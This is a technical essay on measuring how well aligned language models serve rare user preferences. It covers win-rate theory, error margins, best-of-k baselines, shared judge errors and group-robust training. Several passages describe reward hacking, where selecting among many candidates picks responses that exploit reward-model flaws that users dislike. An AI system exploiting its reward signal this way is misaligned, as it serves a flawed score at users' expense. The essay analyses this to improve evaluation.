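The proof by Zhang and Ranganath that only a form of win rate respects the preference data rests on two conditions, and they call an evaluation "grounded" if it meets both. *Preference consistency* covers the simplest case, with one prompt and one fixed response from each system. There, the evaluation must go up whenever people become more likely to prefer the model's response. *Prevalence consistency* covers mixtures. If 30% of prompts come from one source and 70% from another, the overall result must be 30% of the result on the one plus 70% of the result on the other. The same has to hold for mixtures of models and mixtures of baselines. The evaluations $\phi$ that meet both conditions are exactly those of the form

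$$\phi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[\,h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's response, $y_0$ is the baseline's response and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. The ordinary win rate is the case $h(p) = p$.

The conditions come close to assuming the conclusion, because any test set is a mixture of single prompts and any system is a mixture of single responses. Once comparisons between two responses to one prompt have values, the averaging condition determines the value of every other comparison.

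The result still rules out some measures that researchers use, including ranking accuracy, which is how often a language model rates the chosen response in a fixed dataset above the rejected one. Ranking accuracy fails prevalence consistency because the model might almost never write either response. The result also rules out the average score over the worst tenth of prompts, since the worst-tenth average of a combined test is not a weighted average of the worst-tenth averages of its parts. Zhang and Ranganath title this part of their paper "Win Rate is the Only Evaluation that can Matter". That follows only if one already accepts that every prompt and response should count in proportion to how often it occurs, which is the point in dispute for rare preferences.

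Suppose 5% of users hold a rare preference. One method lowers the win rate to 20% for these users and raises it to 52% for everyone else. Its overall win rate is 0.95 × 52 + 0.05 × 20 = 50.4%, so it counts as an improvement. Another method raises the win rate to 80% for the rare group and lowers it to 48% for everyone else. Its overall win rate is 49.6%, so it counts as a decline.

Researchers can avoid this without giving up win rates. In Zhang and Ranganath's framework, researchers choose the prompts, and the preference probabilities depend on whose choices they collect. A win rate on the rare group's prompts, judged by that group's preferences, is just as grounded as the pooled one, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the pooled figure for a claim about that group.

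### What the average hides

The three methods below all have a win rate of 55% on a test of 100 prompts.

| Method | Win rate on 90 prompts | Win rate on the other 10 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain everywhere | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Large gain on a few prompts | 50% | 100% | 55% |
| Large loss on a few prompts | 60% | 10% | 55% |

If a rare preference matters only on those ten prompts, the people who hold it need the method with the large gain, and the method with the large loss makes things much worse for them. A test with one comparison per prompt can't distinguish the three methods, because each should win about 55 comparisons and lose about 45, and any single loss could be due to chance.

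To see the difference, researchers have to generate and judge several fresh pairs for each prompt. With ten pairs per prompt, the method with the large loss would typically win only one of them on each of its bad prompts. A method with a true win rate of 55% on every prompt would do that badly on fewer than one prompt in 200.

The choice of $h$ in Zhang and Ranganath's result can also change which system ranks higher. Suppose 70% of people prefer one system's responses on each of two prompts, while 50% prefer another's on the first prompt and 90% on the second. The ordinary win rate is 70% for both. Under the Bradley-Terry model, average reward is equivalent to using the log-odds for $h$, apart from a constant. The log-odds average 0.85 for the even system and 1.10 for the uneven one, so the uneven system ranks higher. Using the plain logarithm for $h$ puts the even system ahead. All three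 evaluations are grounded, so the theorem doesn't determine which system is better.

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, study the spread across prompts. They fine-tuned language models on a safety dataset that labels how severe each response's harm is. They trained some models to maximise the average probability of beating an opponent's responses, and others with a "risk-sensitive" objective, which puts extra weight on the opponent's responses that the model does worst against. To test the models, they pooled comparisons with eight other models and counted a win only if a judge preferred the response and it was also safer. The table gives the win rate on the worst eighth of prompts in four sets, for one model trained on the average and for the risk-sensitive variant with the most consistent gains.

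| Prompt set | Trained on the average | Risk-sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 27.1% | 37.1% |
| Helpfulness and safety conflict | 33.8% | 40.3% |
| Low-severity harm | 50.8% | 53.6% |
| Highest-severity harm | 57.2% | 60.9% |

The lowest figures come from the random prompts, so a researcher who split the test by severity and looked for problems in the most severe category would have missed them. Labelled categories are useful, but they don't replace a plot of the win rate for each prompt.

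The evidence that risk-sensitive training helps is weaker than Horwitz and colleagues suggest when they write that it "consistently" improves the tail. On the worst quarter of prompts, their five risk-sensitive variants did worse than the model trained on the average in seven of 20 comparisons, and only the variant in the table improved on all four sets. Each set has just 100 prompts, so the worst eighth is about 12 of them. For random prompts, the spreads printed beside the two figures are 12.3 and 9.5 points, about as large as the gain.

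Chance alone can also make a system look weak on some prompts. If a system's true win rate is 50% on every prompt and each prompt is judged eight times, the system will appear to win only about 21% of comparisons on the 12.5% of prompts where it happened to do worst. Researchers can avoid this error by using one batch of comparisons to find the worst prompts and a fresh batch to measure the win rate on them. The same problem arises when they pick the worst of many user groups.

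### Systems that beat each other in a circle

A method that beats a strong baseline on win rate may not beat a weaker one, even with a perfect judge and a single user whose taste never changes. Suppose the user gives every response a score and always prefers the higher one. Suppose also that each of three systems answers any prompt with one of three equally likely responses.

| System | Scores of its responses | Average |
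|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

A wins five of the nine possible pairings of its responses with B's. B wins five of nine against C, and C wins five of nine against A, so each system beats the next with a win rate of 56%. This can happen because a win rate depends only on which response scored higher, not by how much. Disagreement between users can also produce cycles. If three equally large groups rank the systems A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each system beats the next with a win rate of 67%.

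Three papers could therefore each report a win over the previous method, and the last method could still lose to the one that the first paper set out to beat. Zhang and Ranganath prove that when the Bradley-Terry model holds, the language model with the highest possible win rate against one baseline also has the highest possible win rate against every other. But this result applies only to the ideal model, which always gives the best response, and doesn't rank imperfect ones. The circle would remain even if the user in the example chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula instead of always taking the higher score, with A beating B 50.3% of the time, B beating C 53.0% and C beating A 53.0%.

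Hosseini and colleagues provide a rough indication of how often this might matter. They drew sets of 64 responses to the same prompt and compared every pair using a preference model, which estimates the probability that people prefer one response to another. In 73.8% of the sets, the response with the highest average probability of being preferred also beat each of the other 63. In the remaining 26.2%, either no response beat all the others or one did but had a lower average. This suggests that a clear overall winner is common but far from certain. The 26.2% isn't a rate of cycles between systems, because the comparisons are between responses from one language model and the figure doesn't count cycles further down the ranking.

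Two systems' win rates against a shared reference don't show which would win head to head, so supporting the claim requires comparing the method directly with each baseline it mentions.

### The margin of error

A different draw of prompts and responses would have given a slightly different win rate. The standard error estimates how much it would vary:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores $s_i$. With no ties and a win rate near 50%, $s$ is about 0.5. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the win rate.

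Researchers planning a test also need to know its power, the probability that it will detect a real difference. To tell a true win rate $p$ from 50% with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, they need about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

comparisons. For a true rate of 52%, this gives about 4,900.

| Comparisons | 95% margin | Smallest true win rate detected with 80% power |
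|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 64% |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | 56% |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 points | 53% |
| 4,900 | ±1.4 points | 52% |

Two thousand prompts is a large sample for estimating an overall win rate. But if 5% of the prompts come from people with a rare preference, only 100 comparisons concern them, and the margin of error on their win rate is 9.8 points. Collecting 4,900 comparisons for that group by random sampling would take 98,000 prompts, so in practice researchers have to seek the group out.

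Judge error further increases the number of comparisons needed. Detecting a true win rate of 60% takes only about 190 comparisons, but a judge with 60% accuracy lowers the observed win rate to 52%, which takes 4,900 to detect.

Counting ties as half a win makes the margin smaller, because a score of ½ is never far from the average. For the fine-tuned Qwen model, which tied on 55% of pairs, $s$ is 0.32 instead of 0.49. On 100 prompts, the number Hosseini and colleagues sampled from each dataset, the margin is 6.4 points instead of 9.7. The margin shrinks because the judge's verdicts contradicted each other on most of the pairs and the scoring rule gave all of those pairs the same value, so the smaller margin doesn't reflect any more information about which response people prefer.

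A comparison between two methods needs its own margin of error. In another test, Hosseini and colleagues report a win rate of 68% for Best-of-Nash and 64% for ordinary best-of-k selection, each against human-preferred answers. If that test also used 100 prompts and the two results were independent, the margin on the four-point difference could be as wide as 13 points. Because both methods answered the same prompts, it is better to subtract one method's score from the other's on each prompt and calculate the standard error of those differences. The margin shrinks if both methods tend to do well on the same prompts, but it would have to shrink by more than two thirds before a four-point difference could be distinguished from chance.

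### When prompts or users repeat

The standard error formula assumes that every comparison is independent. When researchers judge a pair in both orders, they should give it one score, because the second verdict often just repeats the first. If they counted the verdicts separately, 2,000 pairs would become 4,000 verdicts, and they would report a margin of 1.5 points, which is too small.

Repeated users cause a larger error. If a method suits someone's taste, it will tend to win many of that person's comparisons, so each extra one adds less information than a comparison from someone new. When every user contributes $m$ comparisons and the scores within a user have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the win rate grows by the factor

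$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The median person in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. At that rate, a test set of 2,000 comparisons would represent only about 30 people. Even a correlation of 0.1 between comparisons by the same person would make the variance 7.6 times as large. The 2,000 comparisons would then give only as much information as about 260 independent ones, and the margin of error would be 6 points instead of 2.2.

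Prompts also repeat when researchers test each one at several preference directions. Ten directions on 200 prompts again make 2,000 comparisons, but the method can win all ten comparisons on a prompt that the baseline answered badly. If the correlation within a prompt is 0.3, the margin of error is 4.2 points.

Researchers don't need to guess the correlation, because they can calculate a clustered standard error from the scores:

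$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \hat w)\Big)^2}$$

Each cluster $c$ is one user or one prompt. The formula adds up the deviations within a cluster before squaring them, so a user whose scores are all above average contributes far more than the same scores would if they came from different people. With only a few dozen clusters, the resulting error bar tends to be too small. If both users and prompts appear more than once in the data, clustering on just one of them misses part of the dependence between scores.

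A simpler option is to average each user's scores first and treat each average as one observation. This also changes what the win rate means, because every user now counts equally. In the pooled figure, a user with 200 comparisons counts 20 times as much as one with ten. Equal weighting is usually better for a claim about how many people a method serves.

Judging each prompt more than once is sometimes worthwhile. A researcher who can make 2,000 comparisons can judge 2,000 prompts once each, or 200 prompts ten times each with fresh responses. If the true win rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, the repeated design widens the margin of error on the overall win rate from 2.2 to 3.4 points. But it can reveal a small set of prompts on which the method nearly always loses.

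## The sampling baseline and what beating it shows

Even a precise win rate only compares a method with one baseline. If a method wins 70% of comparisons for a rare preference, it may have found a better way to serve that preference, or it may have generated five responses and kept the best one while the baseline generated only one.

### Common baselines

Researchers mostly use four baselines, and each answers a different question.

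| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| One response generated at the target preference | Does the whole procedure, including its extra computation, beat simply asking the model? |
| The supervised fine-tuned model, which has learned from example answers but not from preferences | Did preference training improve the model it started from? |
| A fixed reference answer | How does the system compare with a standard that stays the same for every method? |
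| Best-of-k at the target preference | Does the method beat ordinary sampling with the same number of candidates? |

The supervised fine-tuned model is a natural baseline for a new training method, but only if every method starts from the same one. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, had a small language model label most of the training comparisons and gave more weight to its more confident labels. They measured how often a reward model scored the trained model's response above the fine-tuned model's. By this measure, training with human labels on 30% of the data beat training with human labels on all of it. But the two methods started from different fine-tuned models, one trained on the responses marked as preferred by human labels and the other on those marked as preferred by the small model's labels. If Afzali and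 colleagues compared each trained model with its own starting point, part of the higher win rate could come from a weaker starting point. Comparing the two trained models directly would avoid this.

A fixed reference answer avoids it too. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) gives the example of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares every system with the same strong model. But for a rare preference, the reference has to suit that preference. If the user wants two sentences and the reference is a page long, almost any system that follows the instruction will win, and the win rates won't separate good systems from mediocre ones.

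Researchers usually need the last baseline in the table to show that a method handles rare preferences better than the model already could. Beating the other baselines doesn't show whether ordinary sampling, with the same number of tries, would have done just as well.

### What extra samples are worth

Suppose a method draws $m$ candidates from a model and a baseline draws $n$ from the same model. Each keeps its highest-scoring candidate, and the same score decides which of the two responses wins. Suppose also that all the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, so ties don't occur.

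Put all $m+n$ candidates in one pool. Each is equally likely to have the highest score, and the method wins exactly when that candidate is one of its own $m$. Therefore

$$P(\text{best-of-}m \text{ beats best-of-}n) = \frac{m}{m+n}$$

Best-of-5 beats a single sample 5/6 of the time, or 83%, although both come from the same model. Best-of-16 beats best-of-5 76% of the time. Even with just one extra candidate, best-of-6 beats best-of-5 about 55% of the time.

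The result holds whatever the shape of the distribution, so it applies to easy and hard prompts, and to preferences that the model serves well or badly. A win rate of 83% against a single sample is therefore no evidence that a method has learned anything about a rare preference.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives best-of-n's win rate against one baseline sample as $n/(n+1)$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is only an upper limit for real language models, because they can produce the same response twice. In its simplest example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and one is better. Best-of-5 almost always finds the better answer, but the single sample also finds it half the time, so the two often tie. With ties counted as half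 a win, best-of-5 wins 73%, and no number of candidates can raise this above 75%.

Repeated answers are common on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", which Beirami and colleagues use in their experiments. They are probably more common, too, for users who want very short answers. The same method could then have a lower win rate against one sample for those users than for users who like long answers, just because short answers vary less.

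The advantage also shrinks if a different score, or a person, judges the result. Suppose the selection score and the judge's score both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have correlation $\rho$ across responses to the same prompt. If $M_5$ is the highest of five selection scores, best-of-5 beats one sample with probability

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho\, M_5}{\sqrt{2-\rho^2}}\right)\right]$$

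where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Comparison | Same score judges | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-5 against one sample | 83% | 77% | 66% |
| Best-of-16 against best-of-5 | 76% | 67% | 59% |

A correlation of 0.5 is fairly weak. Two scores with that correlation agree on which of two random responses is better only two thirds of the time. Yet best-of-5 wins about two thirds of comparisons against a single sample, which many readers would take as a clear improvement to the model.

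### Matching the budget

To remove this advantage, researchers have to give both systems the same number of candidates. The count should include every response a method generates, even drafts. If a method writes five responses and then revises the best one, it has called the model six times, so the baseline should get six candidates.

The method and the baseline also need to use the same score to select candidates. If the method selects for the target preference while the baseline selects for general quality, the method can win by choosing better from equally good candidates. That result may be useful, but it doesn't show whether the method generates better candidates for the preference. Mao and colleagues match both the number of candidates and the selection score in their test of Robust Preference Selection.

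Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, must also be chosen carefully. At a low temperature, five samples may be almost identical, so best-of-5 gains little over one sample. A method that varies its prompts is less affected, and can beat the baseline because the temperature suits only the method. Both systems should at least use the same temperature, but it is fairer to try several temperatures for each on prompts separate from the test prompts, then compare the systems at their best settings.

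The length limit can also favour one system. If responses are cut off at 300 words, a system that writes long answers will have some of them end mid-sentence, and those may have been the best candidates for a user who wants detail.

However, the matched number of candidates should be an upper limit, because more candidates can make a baseline worse. Suppose 1% of a model's responses exploit a flaw in the reward model and get the top score although users dislike them. Best-of-5 will return such a response on about 5% of prompts, and best-of-100 on 63%. This is reward hacking. Hosseini and colleagues note that as the number of candidates grows, the selected response's estimated reward keeps rising while its real performance can fall.

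Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-$k$ is essentially the best possible selection method for win rate if the reward model ranks typical pairs of responses accurately and $k$ is well chosen. The guarantee fails when $k$ is too large. If a method uses 100 candidates, beating best-of-100 may therefore only show that the baseline was over-optimised. Evaluators should choose the baseline's $k$, which may be below 100, using prompts outside the test set.

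### Controlling for varied candidates

Even when all of these settings match, the method and the baseline can differ in how varied their candidates are. Many methods change the prompt for each candidate, for instance by asking for slightly different preferences, while the baseline repeats one prompt. Best-of-k picks the highest-scoring candidate, so a wider spread of scores helps even if the average stays the same. If two pools have normally distributed scores with equal averages but one has a 25% larger standard deviation, the best of five from the wider pool beats the best of five from the narrower pool about 60% of the time, whereas a random candidate from the wider pool beats a random candidate from the narrower one only 50% of the time.

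Variety can also help when different prompts succeed on different questions. Suppose one wording of a request always gets a good answer on half of the questions and never on the rest, while another wording does the reverse. Five samples from one wording get good answers on only half of the questions, but if each sample uses a wording picked at random, at least one of the five is good on 97% of them.

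In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on coding, mathematics and reasoning tasks. (They did not develop DPA or UDPO.) In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 solutions to each problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The table shows how often at least one solution passed all the tests, and how similarly the solutions were worded.

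| Addition to the prompt | Problems solved | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 0.215 |
| Varied roles, such as "mentor" | 82.6% | 0.206 |
| Varied problem-solving instructions | 89.9% | 0.163 |
| Irrelevant text | 81.6% | 0.217 |

With the varied instructions, the same model solved nearly eight percentage points more of the problems in the same number of attempts. Matching the temperature would not have removed this advantage. On another coding test, Wang, Chen and colleagues found that higher temperatures generally helped ordinary sampling, but varied prompts added a gain at each temperature they tried.

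These results don't transfer directly to preferences. A program either passes its tests or fails, so one success among 100 attempts is enough, while a reward model that selects for a preference can miss the best response. The instructions may have helped by giving useful advice as well as by adding variety. Still, a gain of this size could easily account for a claimed improvement on rare preferences. Mao and colleagues rejected smaller changes in preference direction partly because they gave "insufficient diversity over the baseline", so variety may account for some of their method's gain.

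A suitable control keeps the target preference fixed and varies everything else. For a user who wants helpful but short answers, a researcher could write five prompts that all ask for exactly that but suggest different ways to do it:

1. Start with the conclusion.
2. Give one concrete example.
3. Answer as a colleague would in a quick message.
4. Cover only what the user needs to act on.
5. Explain the main reason and leave out background.

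The model writes one response to each prompt, and the control uses the method's own score to select the best one. If the method beats repeated sampling but not this control, its advantage probably comes from variety.

Simple paraphrases of the request may be too weak for this purpose. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared additions ranging from unrelated ideas to a word-for-word repeat of the question, and found that ideas relevant to the task worked best and rephrasings of the question worked less well. The varied roles in the table barely changed the similarity of the solutions or improved the results. A researcher should therefore measure how much the candidates differ under the method and under the control, and adjust the control until the two are close. The spread of selection scores within each pool is the most relevant measure because it directly affects the best score. Text similarity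 can help explain that spread.

The researcher should also test each control prompt on its own. If one raises or lowers the average score, the control changes quality as well as variety. Finally, comparing a random candidate from the method with a random candidate from ordinary sampling shows whether the method generates better responses on average. If the method wins only after selection, it gives the selector a better best response, which can still help users but doesn't show that the typical response is better.

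### When the selector and the judge share errors

A judge's random errors usually make a method look weaker than it is, but errors that the judge shares with the selection model can make the method look stronger. If both overrate confident answers, for example, the selection model tends to pick them and the judge scores them highly, whether or not users like them.

The normal model from earlier shows how much this can matter. Suppose the selection score has a correlation of 0.5 with what users prefer, and so does the judge's score. Users would then choose best-of-5 over one sample 66% of the time. The win rate that the judge reports depends on how the two models' errors are related:

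| Errors of the selector and the judge | Correlation between their scores | Reported win rate | Users' win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.25 | 58% | 66% |
| Largely shared | 0.8 | 77% | 66% |

The judge is equally accurate in both rows, so measuring its agreement with users on random pairs would not reveal the difference. Researchers have to check the judge on the responses that the selector picked. In the second row, agreement between the selector and the judge might look reassuring, although much of it comes from shared mistakes.

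Using the same selection score for the method and the baseline removes only part of the problem. Both systems then select for any error the selector shares with the judge, but a more varied pool contains more extreme examples of that error to select. If the judge and the selector both overrate length, a method whose candidates vary more in length can win by returning longer answers. The effect grows with the number of candidates, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a response that the judge and the selector both badly overrate.

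Choosing a judge from a different model family may not be enough, since developers often train reward models and judges on similar comparisons. The best check is to have people who hold the target preference compare a sample of the selected responses. If the win rate rises with $k$ in the judge's comparisons but not in theirs, the extra gain is probably undetected reward hacking.

### How gain can rise while the level falls

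Even a perfect judge and a well-matched baseline don't show how well a system serves anyone. Suppose users rate responses on a scale from 0 to 10, and that ratings for each system follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the method's average is $\mu_m$ and the baseline's is $\mu_b$, the method's win rate is

$$w = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_m - \mu_b}{1.5\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

| Preference | Method's average | Baseline's average | Win rate |
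|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 7.2 | 7.0 | 54% |
| Rare | 5.0 | 4.0 | 68% |

The method has a much higher win rate on the rare preference, yet its average rating there is 2.2 points lower. The win rate rises because the baseline gets worse faster than the method does. A researcher who tests increasingly unusual preferences could therefore plot a rising win rate while users get steadily worse answers.

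This isn't a fault in the method, since someone with the rare preference is better off with a 5 than a 4. But the large gain isn't evidence that the gap between rare and common preferences is small.

Win rates also depend on how much response scores vary. If the averages stay at 7.2 and 7.0 but the standard deviation falls to 0.3, the win rate rises from 54% to 68%. A difference that users barely notice can produce the same win rate as a difference of a full point.

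Sriraman and Block defend win rates because researchers never observe a true numerical reward, only choices between pairs. Their argument is reasonable for reward-model scores, whose units are largely arbitrary. They also show that a reward model can rank nearly all pairs correctly and still lead to a selection with a poor average reward, because the few pairs it gets wrong may matter a lot. A level measure therefore shouldn't rely only on the reward model's scale.

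### Measuring the level directly

The simplest level measure is the share of responses that meet a requirement anyone can check, such as staying under 100 words. For preferences without such a test, people who hold them can rate each response on its own or say whether it was good enough to use. Researchers can then report the average rating and the share of acceptable responses for both systems, on both common and rare preferences. Average projected scores are easier to collect, but they work better for comparing systems at one preference direction than for comparing directions with each other.

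When a system selects among candidates, its level depends on $k$, but researchers don't need a fresh test for each value. If they rank $n$ candidates for a prompt by selection score, the candidate in place $j$ is the best of a random set of $k$ with probability

$$\frac{\binom{n-j}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With 20 candidates and $k=5$, the top candidate has a weight of 25% and the next about 20%. Averaging people's ratings with these weights estimates the level of best-of-5, and changing the weights gives the level at other values of $k$ from the same ratings. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more efficient estimator that also uses rank probabilities and reuses one pool of samples. The paper tests it on synthetic data and grade-school mathematics problems, so its accuracy on ratings from people with rare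 preferences is unknown.

Correctness is another part of the level, and a judge who considers only preference fit will miss it. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, gave models about 7,200 multiple-choice questions with and without a stated preference. The preferences concerned presentation, such as wanting concise answers or practical examples, so the correct option never changed. Without a stated preference, one model correctly denied that evil spirits can possess people. When told the user liked context and background, it discussed the beliefs of various cultures and then chose "Yes".

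Their main measure, the breakage rate, is the share of previously correct answers that become wrong when the model receives a preference. It was 5.0% for GPT-4.1, 5.6% for Llama-3.3-70B and 26.3% for Mistral-7B, a much smaller model. They also measured how often a model ignored the preference, how often either failure occurred, and how much the set of correctly answered questions changed. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

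The breakage rate overstates the fall in level, because it leaves out questions that the model gets right only when it receives a preference. The measure of how much the set of correct answers changed makes it possible to work these out. For every 1,000 questions that each model answered correctly without a preference, the results imply the following:

| Model | Correct answers lost | Correct answers gained | Net change |
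|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50 | 38 | −12 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56 | 47 | −9 |
| Mistral-7B | 263 | 127 | −136 |

For the two stronger models, gains on other questions offset most of the losses, and overall accuracy fell by only about 1%. Stating a preference seems to have changed which questions they got right more than how many they got right. Mistral-7B got clearly worse.

Some of this instability may have little to do with following preferences. When Okite and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B five preferences irrelevant to the question, such as a liking for vegan skincare, its breakage rate was 5.5%, almost the same as with a relevant one. Any change to the prompt may flip some answers. A test of whether preferences reduce correctness should therefore include an irrelevant addition to the prompt as a control, and report total accuracy alongside the breakage rate.

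The proposed remedy shows why a win rate on preference fit can't replace a measure of correctness. The model answers the question without seeing the preference, then a second call edits the answer to suit the user. For Llama-3.3-70B, this cut breakage from 5.6% to 1.1%, but the rate of failing to follow the preference rose from 4.4% to 5.6%. A judge that looked only at preference fit could score the edited answers as worse, although far fewer of them were wrong. For Mistral-7B, however, breakage rose from 26.3% to 30.9%.

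## Combining results across groups of users

Levels and win rates both describe one group of users at a time, so researchers have to combine groups to make a claim about everyone. The same results can look good or bad depending on how they do this. Suppose a method wins 60% of comparisons among the 90% of users with common preferences, but only 20% among the 10% with a rare preference. If the groups are weighted by size, the overall win rate is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56% and the method looks like an improvement, but it looks like a failure if both groups count equally, because the average is then 40%.

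### What each summary values

The table compares that method, A, with two others. All figures are win rates in per cent, and a different method does best in each of the last three columns.

| Method | Common (90% of users) | Rare (10% of users) | Population-weighted mean | Equal-weight mean | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 56.0 | 40.0 | 20 |
| B | 51 | 80 | 53.9 | 65.5 | 51 |
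| C | 54 | 54 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 54 |

The population-weighted mean gives every user equal weight. It suits claims about the average user, but not claims about people with rare preferences.

The equal-weight mean counts every group equally, so each person in the rare group counts nine times as much as each person in the common group. The result also depends on how researchers divide users into groups. If they split the common group into three groups that each have a 60% win rate, method A's average rises from 40% to 50%. If they split the rare group into three instead, the average falls to 30%.

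The worst-group result depends only on the group with the lowest win rate, so gains to other groups don't change it. It ranks C above B, although B does far more for the rare group. Because a win rate measures gain over a baseline, the group with the lowest win rate may be one the baseline already served well.

Researchers can also report the share of users who are better off, meaning those for whom the method wins more than half the time. This measure counts every user equally and ignores how much each one gains or loses. Researchers can't calculate it from group win rates alone. If all users within each group have the same win rate, method A leaves 90% of users better off, but the same group results are possible with any share from 18% to almost 94%. Researchers therefore need several comparisons from each user to estimate the share.

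One of the best-known results in this field looks different depending on how the groups are averaged. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on two simulated groups and reported that its total accuracy fell from 68.6% on an even mixture to 56.8% on a ten-to-one mixture. Those totals weight the two groups equally. If the groups are instead weighted by their shares of the training data, accuracy on the ten-to-one mixture is 68.9%, slightly higher than on the even mixture. A developer who tracked only that average would not see that accuracy for the minority group had fallen to 42%.

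### Training for the worst group

Some methods build one of these value judgements into training. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapted DPO to minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

$$\min_\pi \max_{g} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

Here $D_g$ is the set of comparisons from group $g$, and each prompt includes a description of the group. The algorithm gives every group a weight. After each comparison, it raises the weight of the group that supplied the comparison, by more if the loss was high, and then updates the model in proportion to that weight. It also corrects for group size, so that a small group isn't disadvantaged by having its comparisons come up less often.

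Focusing on the worst group can make the average worse, so Ramesh and colleagues also propose a compromise with a trade-off parameter $\chi$ between 0 and 1:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g) + \chi \max_g \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

The weights $\mu_g$ set how much each group counts in the first term's average. Suppose one model has losses of 0.40 and 0.90 on two equally weighted groups, and another has losses of 0.70 and 0.75. The first model has the lower average loss, but the second has the lower loss on its worst group. The second model scores better on the objective once $\chi$ exceeds one third. Ramesh and colleagues leave open how to choose $\chi$, which is reasonable because the choice depends on how much average performance a developer will give up.

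One test of group robust training used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from different countries. It trained the small model Gemma-2B on data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with a squared loss in place of DPO's. Compared with ordinary training, group robust training lowered the highest loss of any country, raised the lowest accuracy and made the losses more even. If the paper numbers the groups in the order it lists the countries, the two with the worst results at the start were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data of the five, so giving more weight to small groups would not have fixed its results.

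This experiment measured loss and accuracy but did not evaluate generated text. Accuracy is how often the model ranks a country's most popular answer above another answer picked at random. If 40% of a country chose one answer and 35% chose another, training always treats the first as the winner and sometimes treats the second as the loser. The method therefore protects each country's most popular answers from being outweighed by those of other countries, but does nothing for people who disagree with their own country's most popular answer.

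MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, applies the same principle to reward models. It alternates between assigning each person to the reward model that best explains their choices and refitting each reward model to the people assigned to it. In the researchers' test with two simulated groups, this sorted everyone correctly by the fourth round. The method then trains the language model with reinforcement learning, at each step using the reward model of the group that currently has the lowest average reward.

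Chakraborty and colleagues tested generated text, using GPT-4 as the judge and each model's starting point as the baseline. The table gives the win rate, in per cent, for whichever of the two groups did worse.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, even mixture | Single reward, ten-to-one mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| P2 | 54.5 | 53.7 | 46.0 |
| P3 | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

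MaxMin-RLHF has a large lead over the last column, but the comparison may not be fair. Chakraborty and colleagues' description suggests that MaxMin-RLHF learned its reward models from an even mixture of users. If so, the right comparison is with the middle column, where the lead is only 0.8 to 5.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance with 50 test prompts. Much of the apparent benefit could come from balanced data.

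The objective also compares rewards that have no common scale, because Bradley-Terry training leaves an arbitrary constant in each group's scores. Suppose one group's average reward is 2.0 and another's is 1.5, so the second counts as worse off. Adding 1 to all of the second group's scores fits that group's choices equally well, but now the first group counts as worse off. *MPO* (2025) shows that the max-min objective is a weighted sum of rewards, with the weights chosen to make the sum as low as possible. An arbitrary constant can therefore put all of the weight on the wrong group.

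### When the average win rate misses average satisfaction

A developer who cares only about the average user might still want to know whether a population-weighted win rate tracks average satisfaction. *Distortion of AI Alignment* shows that it can fail badly. In its model, each user $i$ assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1, and chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u_i(x) - u_i(y))\big)$$

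This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to each person separately. Here $\beta$ sets how reliably people choose the response they value more. It is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO.

Suppose $\beta = 5$ and 20% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses A, while the majority only slightly prefers the alternatives and chooses them over A about 62% of the time. A therefore wins about half of its comparisons with each of the others, even though its average utility is 2.5 times theirs (0.20 versus 0.08).

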